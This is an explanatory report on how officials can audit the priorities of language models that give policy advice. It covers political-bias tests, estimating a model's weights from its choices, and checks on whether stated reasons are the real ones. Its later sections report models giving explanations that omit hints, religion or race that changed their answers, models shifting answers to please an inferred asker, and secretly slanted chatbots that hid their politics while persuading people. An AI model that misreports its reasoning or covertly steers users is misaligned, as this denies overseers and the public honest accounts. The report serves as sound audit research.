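Hosseini and Khanna then gave the models ready-made divisions to choose from. GPT-4o now picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it. When the models had to work out a division themselves, they tended to give each item in turn to whoever valued it most, which rarely leads to equality. GPT-4o's and Claude's apparent preference for efficiency may therefore have come from the method they used. An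 official could get different priorities by asking one of these models to design a housing scheme than by asking it to choose among four.

These models are now old, and the human answers are a weaker benchmark than they seem. Equality was the most popular answer to that problem, but only a third of participants proposed it, so a model that always gave the most popular human answer would still be taking a side.

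### Scoring presidents

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) asked five chatbot set-ups to score 40 actions by the last four American administrations and 15 hypothetical reforms. The set-ups were Mistral, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two settings of Claude Opus 5. Each scored every item twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, producing 16,500 judgements in total.

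The set-ups scored presidential actions on a scale from −5 to +5. All five ranked the administrations in the same order, with average scores of +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second. When two set-ups scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs in only 4.3% of pairs.

The prompt had already settled many of the questions people disagree about. It told the chatbots to consider the 50 years after each action and to count only effects on the United States. One of the actions was the closure of USAID, the main American foreign aid agency, and the instruction excluded deaths abroad. Someone who thinks those deaths matter, or who cares mostly about the next ten years, would need a different scale.

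The prompts also set how many lives count as much as a given share of national income. For presidential actions, a score of 4 starts at about 50,000 lives or 1% of long-run national income. For the reforms, it starts at 500,000 lives or the same 1%, so a life counts ten times as much relative to income in the first prompt as in the second. Because the prompts supplied these rates, the chatbots' agreement on the scores doesn't show that they would have chosen the same rates themselves.

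Claude Opus 5 helped select the 40 actions, and an administration's average depends on which of its actions are on the list. The descriptions also mattered. For example, the description of the Biden administration's vaccination campaign included "several hundred thousand US lives saved", and the scale gives 5 points for about 250,000 lives, so a chatbot could get the score almost directly from the description. Each item also named the administration responsible. Vasilyev did not test whether this affected the scores. Comparing each prompt with a copy that omits the name could show whether it did.

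Agreement of this kind is evidence that the models' ratings are stable. A model that rated the closure of USAID −3 on Monday and +3 on Tuesday would be useless as an adviser, and these models mostly avoided such reversals. But stable ratings can still be wrong, and Vasilyev notes in the list of limitations that "robustness is not correctness." The chatbots might agree because the evidence is clear, because they share a slant, or because the prompt left them little to disagree about. A shared slant is possible because three of the five set-ups came from Anthropic, and developers train on much of the same text.

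The services changed during the month without any clear notice to users. Mistral moved the account to a new version of its product on 27 September. The average absolute value of its scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its confidence fell from about 4 to 3 out of 5. The most visible signs of the change in the interface were a renamed option and, a day later, a missing one. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its training cutoff as August instead of January, and on the same days it rated the reforms as less important.

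The strangest change was in Claude Opus 5. Both settings became much more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released the model's successor. They scored 8% and 14% of the actions as zero, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. They then returned to normal, and Vasilyev could not find the cause. An auditor who tested only that week would have described a more cautious adviser than the one people used for the rest of the month.

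### Left, right or both

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six models on 30 political questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The models had to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter looked for phrases in each answer that supported a left-leaning or right-leaning position and classed the answer as left, right or both. The Post then asked every question five more times and had another AI model class the answers. The share of answers in each class remained relatively stable.

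Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, both sides in 17% and only right-leaning arguments in 3%. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company, gave only left-leaning arguments in 40%, both sides in 27% and only right-leaning arguments in 33%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% of its answers and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 93%. The rest of their answers gave only left-leaning arguments. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave left-only answers 70% of the time and Arya 50%, even though the social media company Gab says it built Arya on conservative principles.

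OpenAI and Google told the Post that they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way and that it usually has more room for context. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, tested that objection by removing the restrictions one after another.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
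|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the same prompt | similar | 38.0% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit clearly matters, but it doesn't force a model to take one side. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit. Short answers are also realistic in government. If a minister wants two lines on the congestion charge and only one argument fits, it matters which one the model keeps. The short answers are therefore a fairly good test of what ChatGPT puts first, though they are a poor guide to how it usually discusses politics.

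The last row of the table depends on another value judgement, about which disagreements count. The replication kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, where answering no is weak evidence of left-wing views. But it also made the selection of questions depend on current opinion in two parties.

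An answer can mention both sides and still recommend one of them. The replication had two newer models regrade the answers for this kind of preference. With fringe questions excluded, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. GPT-5.5 therefore looks biased in about 16% of its answers by one measure and 73% by the other. The second figure is more relevant to a council that wants a recommendation, because the preference affects the ranking.

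### Where the centre lies

The Post treated answers that presented both sides as balanced, a standard many scholars reject. Gemini was the only model that offered an argument for conquering territory, and few people would consider that a strength. Schaul also reports the view that a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit the stronger side.

Other tests found different political leanings. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. In the Post's test, however, Grok gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones, and Gemini was almost perfectly balanced.

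*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had eight models play through political dilemmas and three models grade them on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The graders included Claude, which was also one of the eight. Seven models scored between about +25 and +39, while Grok scored −8, too close to zero to count as a clear lean. But the graders also gave +15.5 to an answer designed to be balanced. If that answer really was balanced, part of the seven models' apparent lean came from the graders.

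How left-wing a model appears also depends on the country the test was written for. A position in favour of public health insurance would probably look more left-wing in an American test than in a Danish one. Researchers in Denmark gave several models a newspaper's candidate test from the 2022 Danish election, and all of them scored at the centre or to the left of it, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026).

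*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave nine models the official texts of Swiss popular votes in four languages. The models' answers sounded progressive on general questions but were near the centre on the actual proposals. Councils also vote on specific proposals, such as a bus lane with a particular cost, rather than on general questions such as whether cities should have fewer cars.

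Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compared six models' answers to survey questions with those of Democrats and Republicans. When the prompt suggested that the asker was conservative, the share of answers closer to the Democrats' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. A hint that the asker was a progressive Democrat moved the answers only about an eighth as much. One possible reason is that models already answer a question with no such hint as if a left-leaning researcher had asked it. The models may still have a leaning of their own, but a test with a single prompt can't separate that leaning from the effect of who seems to be asking.

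Some results hold under most of these changes. Grok usually comes out to the right of its rivals, and the other large American models usually come out left of centre on American questions. The Blaze's *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing* (2026) reports that a hobbyist's recent runs of the Political Compass, a 62-question online quiz, showed the same pattern in newer models, including Grok 4.6. This is weak evidence, since The Blaze is partisan and the quiz only asks for agreement with short statements.

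A council also can't predict much about a model's budget advice from knowing that the model leans left. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* reports that all four models spent sparingly on pensions, although a left-leaning model might be expected to spend generously. The safest way to learn a model's default priorities on a transport plan is to test it on transport plans, in the format the council will use, with several wordings and on several days.

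### Whether people follow the model

A model's priorities matter more if they change what people choose. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2024) asked people to divide $100 of public money among schools, welfare, public safety and veterans. The participants then discussed the budget with a language model and divided the money again. Some got a neutral model, and others got one that the researchers had secretly instructed to be liberal or conservative but to hide its politics, for example by avoiding the word "Republican".

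People moved their money towards the model's side, even when it opposed their own party's. According to the summary in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), knowing more about AI protected them a little, but noticing that the model was biased hardly helped. The liberal and conservative models used much the same persuasive techniques, but the liberal model framed the issues in terms of fairness and the conservative model in terms of security.

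The crowdsourced study then tested framing without open partisanship. Its chatbots seemed neutral but argued from a value such as fiscal conservatism, and the researchers measured how people's preferences for the US budget shifted afterwards. They conclude that subtle framing can affect civic judgements without any false statements. These chatbots are closer to what an official would encounter, since few commercial models are openly partisan but any of them may describe a plan mainly by its cost.

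Researchers deliberately slanted the models in both experiments, so the results don't show how much an ordinary model's default priorities would influence people. The effect is probably smaller, but even a small shift can change the outcome of a close decision. In the transport example, the bus lanes rank first if the weight on poor households rises from 0.3 to 0.37 and the weight on travel time falls to match.

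Warnings may help more than Fisher's results suggest. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model was less persuasive on economic policy when researchers had first told Americans that models like ChatGPT learn from a lot of left-leaning or right-leaning material and answer accordingly. Fisher's participants had to notice the bias for themselves during the conversation, which may explain the difference. But a general warning can also make people discount the model's sound arguments along with the slanted ones. If a council member instead knew that the model had valued a minute of travel time at $24, they could change that figure and keep the rest of the advice.

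## Inferring a system's weights from its choices

A language model's advice seldom includes the weight it gives to a minute of travel time relative to a poor household's money, but an auditor can estimate that weight from the model's choices. Policy capturing uses statistics to estimate a decision-maker's weights from many of its decisions. Economists have used similar methods to study public agencies for half a century. *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (McFadden, 1976) studied how the California Division of Highways chose its freeway routes and inferred a rule that the agency behaved as if it were following.

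These methods can also reveal a criterion that planners would rather not list. In *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) compared the plan for California's high-speed railway with alternative designs and found that the planners had a strong preference for political support.

### From choices to weights

Suppose an auditor wants to infer the weights a model gives to travel time, poor households and air quality. The city's three plans allow only three comparisons, so the auditor makes up a few hundred more pairs of plans. The auditor sets each score independently, so that fast plans are as likely to be dirty as clean, and drops any pair in which one plan is at least as good as the other on every score, because every set of weights would give the same answer. The model then chooses between the plans in each pair several times, in a new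 conversation each time, with each plan listed first half the time.

The next step is to fit a logistic regression to the answers:

P(A over B) = logistic(Σ wᵢ(xᵢA − xᵢB)), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here, xᵢA is plan A's score on criterion i, and wᵢ is the coefficient on that criterion. A computer searches for the coefficients that make the model's actual choices most probable.

Suppose the estimated coefficients are 5 for travel time, 3 for poor households and 2 for air. Comparing the congestion charge with the bus lanes then gives a sum of 5 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the formula predicts that the model picks the charge 65% of the time. Dividing each coefficient by their total of 10 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These match the first council member's weights, which imply a value of about $67 per minute.

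If the coefficients were 50, 30 and 20, the weights would be the same, but the model would pick the charge more than 99% of the time. The ratios between the coefficients show the model's priorities, and the size of the coefficients shows how consistently its choices follow those priorities.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, ran a test of this kind on invented policies. Each policy had a low, medium or high rating for effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation, and the model had to choose which of two policies would improve a community more over five years. The researchers used 400 pairs, showed each pair in four versions that varied the order, and asked for each answer three times. They tested four fairly small models, each with and without extended reasoning.

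The fitted weights correctly predicted 83.2% of the models' choices on 100 new policy pairs, ranging from 66% for one model to 89% for another. A rule that weighted all four ratings equally was 11% less accurate across policies, drugs and software. As a sanity check, Freedman and Toni replaced one of the drug ratings with an irrelevant feature, the thickness of the label's border. The fitted weights made border thickness the main factor in only about 1% of choices. Still, about one in six of the policy predictions was wrong, so the weights describe a tendency better than they predict a particular recommendation.

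The method also works on models that grade other models' answers. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted weights on 87 attributes and found that Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions more heavily than correctness, while Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy more heavily than correctness. Developers use such graders to train models, so a grader's weights could carry over into the next model's default priorities.

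### Ten models and a court

A system's estimated weights are easier to judge when compared with another decision-maker's. The lens model, which psychologists developed to study human judgement, treats a decision as a weighted sum of visible cues, so a researcher can fit the same formula to two decision-makers and compare their weights. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) uses this method to compare language models with the European Court of Human Rights.

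The researchers took 1,000 of the court's decisions on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. A language model coded each case on 45 yes-or-no features, on matters such as delays and access to a lawyer. Ten models then decided the cases from structured profiles. The researchers fitted one set of weights to the court's decisions and a separate set to each model's decisions.

To compare two sets of weights, a and b, they used cosine similarity:

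cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The formula treats the two sets of weights as arrows and measures how closely their directions match. The result is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, 0 if the arrows are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Negative values are possible here because a feature can count for or against a violation.

Similarity to the court's weights ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to +0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 also scored above 0.8, while Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were close to zero. Neither a model's price nor its results on general benchmarks predicted its score. (GPT-5.4-mini also coded the cases, which may have helped it, though Grok scored almost the same.)

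Two sets of weights can be very similar and still favour different options. The two council members' weights, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 against 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, have a cosine similarity of 0.34/0.38, or 0.89, yet one member prefers the charge and the other prefers the bus lanes. The court's weights are also only approximate. Given one case with a violation and one without, the formula fitted to the court's own decisions ranks them correctly about 71% of the time, so it leaves out much of what influenced the judges.

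Weller and Barkett then told the models which features had been strong, moderate or weak indicators in the court's past decisions. Eight of the ten models moved closer to the court, and the gain was statistically significant for three. GPT-5.4-nano rose from −0.21 to about 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from −0.06 to about 0.63. The models that already resembled the court had little room to improve.

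In another condition, the researchers showed each model how its weights differed from the court's and told it to correct itself. This helped Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly more than the list of indicators had. But the similarity between Grok's weights and the court's fell by 0.35, so feedback can also worsen weights that were already close to the court's.

### Five lenders with similar accuracy

In the court cases, models with weights closer to the court's also made more accurate decisions. Weller and Barkett found no such reliable link when five models judged 600 applicants from old German consumer credit data, half of them labelled good risks and half bad.

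| Model | Applicants classed as good risks | Accuracy | Similarity to the lender's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 5.5% | 52.5% | 0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.2% | 53.5% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.5% | 48.8% | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 50.5% | 44.2% | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.0% | 48.3% | −0.03 |

DeepSeek would have approved 33 of the 600 applicants and GPT-5.4-mini 408, but their accuracy differed by only about four percentage points. Because half the applicants would repay and half wouldn't, a lender would be right half the time whether it refused everybody or approved everybody. But refusing everybody turns away customers who would have repaid, while approving everybody means lending to people who won't.

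Cosine similarity doesn't capture this difference, because it compares the weights on the applicants' characteristics but not the threshold for approval. Two lenders with identical weights would have a similarity of 1 even if one approved ten times as many people. An auditor should therefore report the approval rate as well as the weights.

The lender's weights were also a doubtful target, because its old decisions gave noticeable weight to applicants' sex and marital status and to whether they were foreign workers. When Weller and Barkett told the models about the lender's weights, the models relied more on the applicant's current account and on the length and size of the loan. They did not rely more on sex and marital status, and four of the five relied less on foreign-worker status.

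That may be a refusal to discriminate, or the models may just have been bad at following the lender's policy. They performed close to chance, while a simple formula fitted to the data reached 71.5%. Weller and Barkett leave both explanations open.

### Who counted in Mexico's cash payments

Even accurate weights on people's characteristics don't show whose welfare counts for more in a policy. A programme may rank one family above another because that family's welfare counts for more, or because that family would gain more from the money.

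Suppose a payment would raise one family's welfare by 3 points and another's by 2, and the programme pays the first family. That choice is consistent with giving both families equal weight, or with giving the first family up to a third less weight than the second, since 3 × 2/3 = 2.

*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) separates the two explanations for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households about $20 a month on average. The programme ranked households by a poverty score. It enrolled 320 villages in 1998, chosen at random from 506, and left the other 186 until 2000, so researchers could measure the payments' effects.

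They began by estimating how much each kind of household gained. On average, the payments raised consumption by about 16% and reduced young children's sick days, but had no clear effect on missed school. Consumption rose considerably more in Indigenous households than in others.

The researchers then looked for the values that would best justify the ranking, given those gains. In their model, the value of paying household i is

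ΔSᵢ = wᵢ × (Σⱼ bⱼΔvᵢⱼ + a)

Here, Δvᵢⱼ is the household's estimated gain on outcome j, bⱼ is the value the policy puts on that outcome, a is the value of making the payment regardless of its effects, and wᵢ is the weight on the household's welfare. The computer searches for the values of w, b and a that make the actual ranking most probable.

Björkegren and colleagues found that PROGRESA's ranking implied about 17% less weight on indigenous households than on others, after accounting for indigenous households' larger gains from the programme. PROGRESA ranked them about 60% higher than similar households, but equal weights would have placed them even higher. The ranking did imply extra weight on households that were poorer, larger or less educated. It also implied a higher value on consumption than the households themselves placed on it.

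The 17% figure depends on how the analysis is done. The main analysis uses the logarithm of consumption, so a 10% rise counts the same for everyone and an extra peso counts for more in a poor household. When the researchers counted pesos equally, or used only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking, the weight on indigenous households was slightly positive. Both weights were still much smaller than the ranking alone suggests, so the safer conclusion is that most of the apparent favouritism reflected larger benefits to those households.

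The method also requires assuming that some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not the weight the policy gives it. Otherwise, the weights alone could explain any ranking. Björkegren and colleagues made this assumption about details such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in the household.

In 2023 the researchers surveyed 429 people in Mexico, who wanted a slightly higher weight on indigenous households. The programme's revised score from 2003 had already moved in that direction. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) calls the procedure a "value audit" and says campaigners could run one without the government's permission. They would still need good estimates of who benefits, which usually require a trial.

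### When a belief looks like a value

PROGRESA's designers drew up the ranking before anyone had measured the programme's effects. They may have believed all households would gain equally and deliberately favoured indigenous ones. The estimates show which values fit the ranking given the real effects, but the designers may have held different values.

The city example shows how little one choice reveals. Suppose a model picks the charge over the bus lanes. If it accepts the council's scores and adds them up, then 0.4w₁ + 0.2w₃ > 0.6w₂. Since the weights add up to 1, this becomes

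w₂ < 0.4 − 0.2w₃

The auditor learns only that the weight on poor households is below 0.4 minus 0.2 times the weight on air quality. That rules out 45% of all possible sets of weights. The model might give poor households a weight of 0.35 or 0.

More questions narrow this down. The auditor can make the charge gradually worse until the model switches to the bus lanes. Suppose it switches when the charge costs each poor household $200 a year instead of $120. With the cost back at $120, it switches when the charge's air score falls from 0.8 to 0.5. At each switching point the two plans are equally good, which gives two equations:

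0.4w₁ + 0.2w₃ = 0.8w₂

0.4w₁ − 0.1w₃ = 0.6w₂

The only weights that satisfy both and add up to 1 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

All of this assumes that the model uses the council's scores. With those scores and equal weights, a system would rate the charge and the bus lanes the same, at 0.63. But suppose it gives the bus lanes 0.4 for poor households instead of 0.8, which corresponds to a cost of $40 a year per household. The bus lanes then total 0.5 and the system picks the charge. An auditor might conclude that it gives too little weight to poor households, when it only has a more pessimistic forecast for the bus lanes. The council could correct that forecast with evidence, but it would have to overrule a low weight.

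Further questions can separate the two explanations:

- In a new conversation, the auditor asks how the bus lanes would change a poor household's yearly costs. An answer of $40 more, where the council expects $120 less, exposes the belief.
- The auditor tells the system to assume that the bus lanes save each poor household $160, a score of 0.9. The system with equal weights now prefers the bus lanes by 0.67 to 0.63. A system with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 still prefers the charge by 0.67 to 0.64.
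- The auditor removes the plans' names and gives only the scores. If the choice changes when the names return, the system is using something it associates with buses or charges that isn't in the scores.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated beliefs from values in four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and separately asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They used both sets of answers to estimate how heavily the model weighed the harm of a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. These estimates reproduced between 61% and 82% of each model's decisions.

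Giving a model facts can change the values its choices imply as well as its beliefs. When Yamin and colleagues put the correct probability in the question, the models deferred less often, as if deferring had become worse relative to making a mistake. Telling a model to assume a saving of $160 could have the same side effect, so it is worth asking for the model's own forecast as well.

That forecast doesn't have to be exact, since random errors of about 10% in the stated probabilities changed the typical cost estimates by no more than 2.5%. But a model that consistently misreported its beliefs in one direction could still mislead the auditor, because those errors wouldn't cancel out.

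Yamin and colleagues also told the models how much weight to give each kind of mistake. The weights implied by the models' choices usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. GPT-5's weights moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases with high reasoning effort and in 25% with minimal effort. A council that states its own weights in a question should therefore estimate the model's weights again afterwards.

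### Criteria that move together

Less traffic usually means both faster trips and cleaner air. Suppose every plan the auditor uses has the same score for travel as for air. The system's choices then reveal only the combined weight on the two criteria. A combined weight of 0.7 could be 0.5 for travel and 0.2 for air, or 0.7 for travel and 0 for air. Both splits fit every choice equally well, but they rank the city's real plans differently. The bus lanes score higher than the wider road under the first split (0.61 to 0.52) and lower under the second (0.59 to 0.64).

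When the criteria overlap only partially, statisticians can still estimate separate weights, though less precisely, and different measures of a criterion's importance may give different results. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends the plain regression coefficient, which is the expected change in a rating for each unit of change in one criterion. Unlike other measures, it shouldn't depend on how strongly the criteria are correlated in the sample.

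Invented plans avoid most of the problem, and a language model will judge thousands of them, which no highway agency would do. But some invented plans will combine effects in absurd ways. If a plan doubles traffic and also cleans the air, for example, the model may replace the stated score with its own guess without saying so.

### Rules that are not weighted sums

Logistic regression will produce weights even for a decision-maker who doesn't use any. The resident who insists on six minutes saved and no loss for poor households prefers the wider road to both of its rivals. No weighted sum can rank it above both, so two consistent answers are enough to show that a list of weights would misrepresent the resident's view.

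Without such a clear contradiction, an auditor can change one score in small steps. The chance that the model picks the plan changes gradually if the model uses a weighted sum, but jumps if it applies a cut-off, for instance as soon as poor households start to lose money. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated what models would pay for features of hotel rooms, and reports sharp rule-based boundaries of this kind among the cases where its estimates failed. Some estimates were negative, as if the model would pay to avoid a feature.

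Testing the formula on choices that weren't used to fit it is a good general check, but a high score doesn't prove that the formula is right. If only 5% of the test plans make poor households worse off, a formula that omits the system's absolute refusal to harm them can still predict 95% of the choices. The auditor should separately check the cases where somebody loses badly, since those are the ones people will dispute.

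### Inconsistent choices

Models also give inconsistent answers. In Freedman and Toni's test, two answers to the same problem agreed about 73% of the time when the order or the random draw changed. If the variation is purely random, it shrinks all the coefficients but leaves their ratios roughly intact, so the auditor can still recover the priorities from enough answers.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. A model that tends to choose whichever plan comes first will appear to give little weight to poor households if the auditor always lists the charge first. The auditor can detect this bias by swapping the order and measure it by adding a constant to the formula. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models were coherent about risk and return when choosing investments, but often treated identical portfolios differently when their labels or positions changed.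 A simple test for this is to offer a model the same plan twice under different names.

Short-sightedness can also be mistaken for a value judgement. If bus lanes disrupt traffic for a year before they help anyone, a model that considers only the first year will reject them no matter how much weight it gives to poor households. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences together with habits such as looking only one step ahead, repeating the previous action and occasionally choosing at random. The study used three games in which players can help themselves or protect a shared interest. Estimates that allowed for these habits predicted new choices better than estimates that assumed perfect planning.

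A formula fitted to one game also helped to predict behaviour in the others, so the estimates captured more than the quirks of a single task. Abels and colleagues also measured the models' preferences with standard economic tests, which mostly isolate one motive at a time. These preferences did not consistently predict what the models did when motives conflicted. A model that shows concern for poor households in a simple test may therefore still give up their money for small improvements in travel time or air quality.

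## Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Estimating the weight a system gives each factor takes hundreds of its choices, but a council usually has one recommendation and a paragraph of reasons. The council can dispute the factors that produced the recommendation if the paragraph includes them, but otherwise it may debate points that would not have changed the advice.

### What an explanation should contain

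Suppose a system with weights of 0.5 for travel time, 0.3 for poor households and 0.2 for air quality recommends the congestion charge. A good explanation would list those three criteria and state that a minute off the average trip counts as much as $67 a year for each poor household. It would include the fact that each poor household would lose $120 a year, and that the bus lanes came second, scoring 0.61 to the charge's 0.67. It would also describe changes that would put the bus lanes first, such as valuing the minute at less than about $49, or finding that the charge saves less than 7.8 minutes instead of nine.

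The council can use that last item to identify which disagreements matter to the recommendation. The recommendation is the same whether the charge saves eight minutes or nine, but if some engineers think it saves seven, the council should settle that question before it votes.

An optimiser's formula supplies all of this. With a language model, an auditor has to check each claim in the explanation separately.

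### Reasons, reasoning and measurements

When an official asks a chatbot why it recommended the charge, the model writes a reason after the fact, and that reason can be wrong even about simple matters. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

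Visible reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer, is more likely to be the real explanation than reasons given afterwards. The model processes this text when it generates the answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the model may also select an answer early and then write an argument for it.

In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes one part of the input and records whether the recommendation changes. The test doesn't depend on the reasons the model gives.

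Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful explanation. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite could change the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning and not on some other cause. The explanation must include every critical factor, though it needn't describe every calculation. The reasoning should also be sound by the standards of its field, but they apply this requirement less strictly because an explanation can accurately describe bad reasoning.

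### Hints that models use but don't mention

Researchers often test for disclosure by planting a hint and checking whether the model's explanation mentions using it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included statements that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key.

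The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. In 69.7% of them, a separate model judged that the visible reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. This acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

The rates varied more by type of hint. The models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. This could be a problem for government advice, because an official's prompt is much more likely to include an authority's opinion, such as the mayor's support for the charge, than a stolen answer key.

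However, the result for the professor depends heavily on how the responses are judged. Young also classified the cases by searching for keywords and sending the unclear ones to a panel of three models. By that method, the tested models acknowledged the professor 97.3% of the time, more often than any other hint. This rate is probably higher partly because a keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while the judge looked for signs that the reasoning relied on the professor's view. The wording of the hints may matter too. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier study with less explicit hints found 39%. It seems safe to conclude that models often leave out something that changed their answer, but the exact rates are unreliable.

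Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers, using only keywords to detect mentions of the hint. The models mentioned it in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in their final answers in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but answers to multiple-choice questions are often short and may have no room for it. Either way, an official whose software hides the reasoning would miss most of the mentions.

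### What goes unmentioned in hiring and lending

A planted hint is artificial, so *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for unmentioned factors in more ordinary decisions. Seven models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students. For each task, another model read 30 cases and proposed factors that might matter, such as an applicant's gender or how formally they wrote. The researchers' program then wrote two versions of each case that differed in one factor and compared the decisions. It reported a factor if the effect was too large to be chance and the deciding model cited the factor in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

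The hiring task used 1,336 applications for a software engineering job. Five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly without giving gender or race as a reason. These effects were generally 3 to 5 percentage points, which is too small to notice in a handful of applications but would add up over the many that a large employer receives.

In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions than for other applicants. One pair of applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about religion. The model's stated reason for rejecting one applicant was a high debt-to-income ratio, but its stated reason for approving the other was that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Its explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

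Anyone who read only one of the two decisions would probably find its reasoning acceptable. A policy briefing could do the same with the $120 that each poor household loses, calling it "a modest cost" when it recommends the charge and "a serious burden" when it doesn't. The figure would be accurate both times, but the adjective would hide how much weight the loss was given.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect and leave it to others to decide whether an effect is wrong. When they secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, their method caught 85% of the planted preferences. It can't find a factor that nobody proposes, and it can miss one that the model mentions only in passing. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, sometimes only to call them irrelevant, and the method sometimes counted such remarks as disclosure. Applicants' backgrounds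 may therefore have affected Grok's admissions decisions even though the method found no hidden factors in them.

### Supplying what the model said was missing

Models also justify their choices by explaining what was wrong with the alternatives. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), several small open models answered quiz questions by choosing from four or six candidate answers, such as films, each described in a short profile. Each model then named a candidate it had ruled out and said what that candidate's profile lacked.

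In one case, a model rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, and the model switched to that film. An unrelated sentence of similar length left its choice unchanged. (The added fact was false, but the test needed only to supply the kind of information the model had called missing.)

Few of the overall results were this clear. Rastogi tested three models choosing among four options and looked at cases where only one of the two sentences moved the choice to the rejected option. The relevant sentence did so about 3.6 times as often as the unrelated one. The difference wasn't statistically significant for three other models, or when the first three chose among six options.

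The strongest result came from the six-option test, where an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had criticised than when he added it to another profile. Some of the switching therefore depended on where the new text appeared. Without this control, that switching could have been mistaken for evidence that the stated reason mattered.

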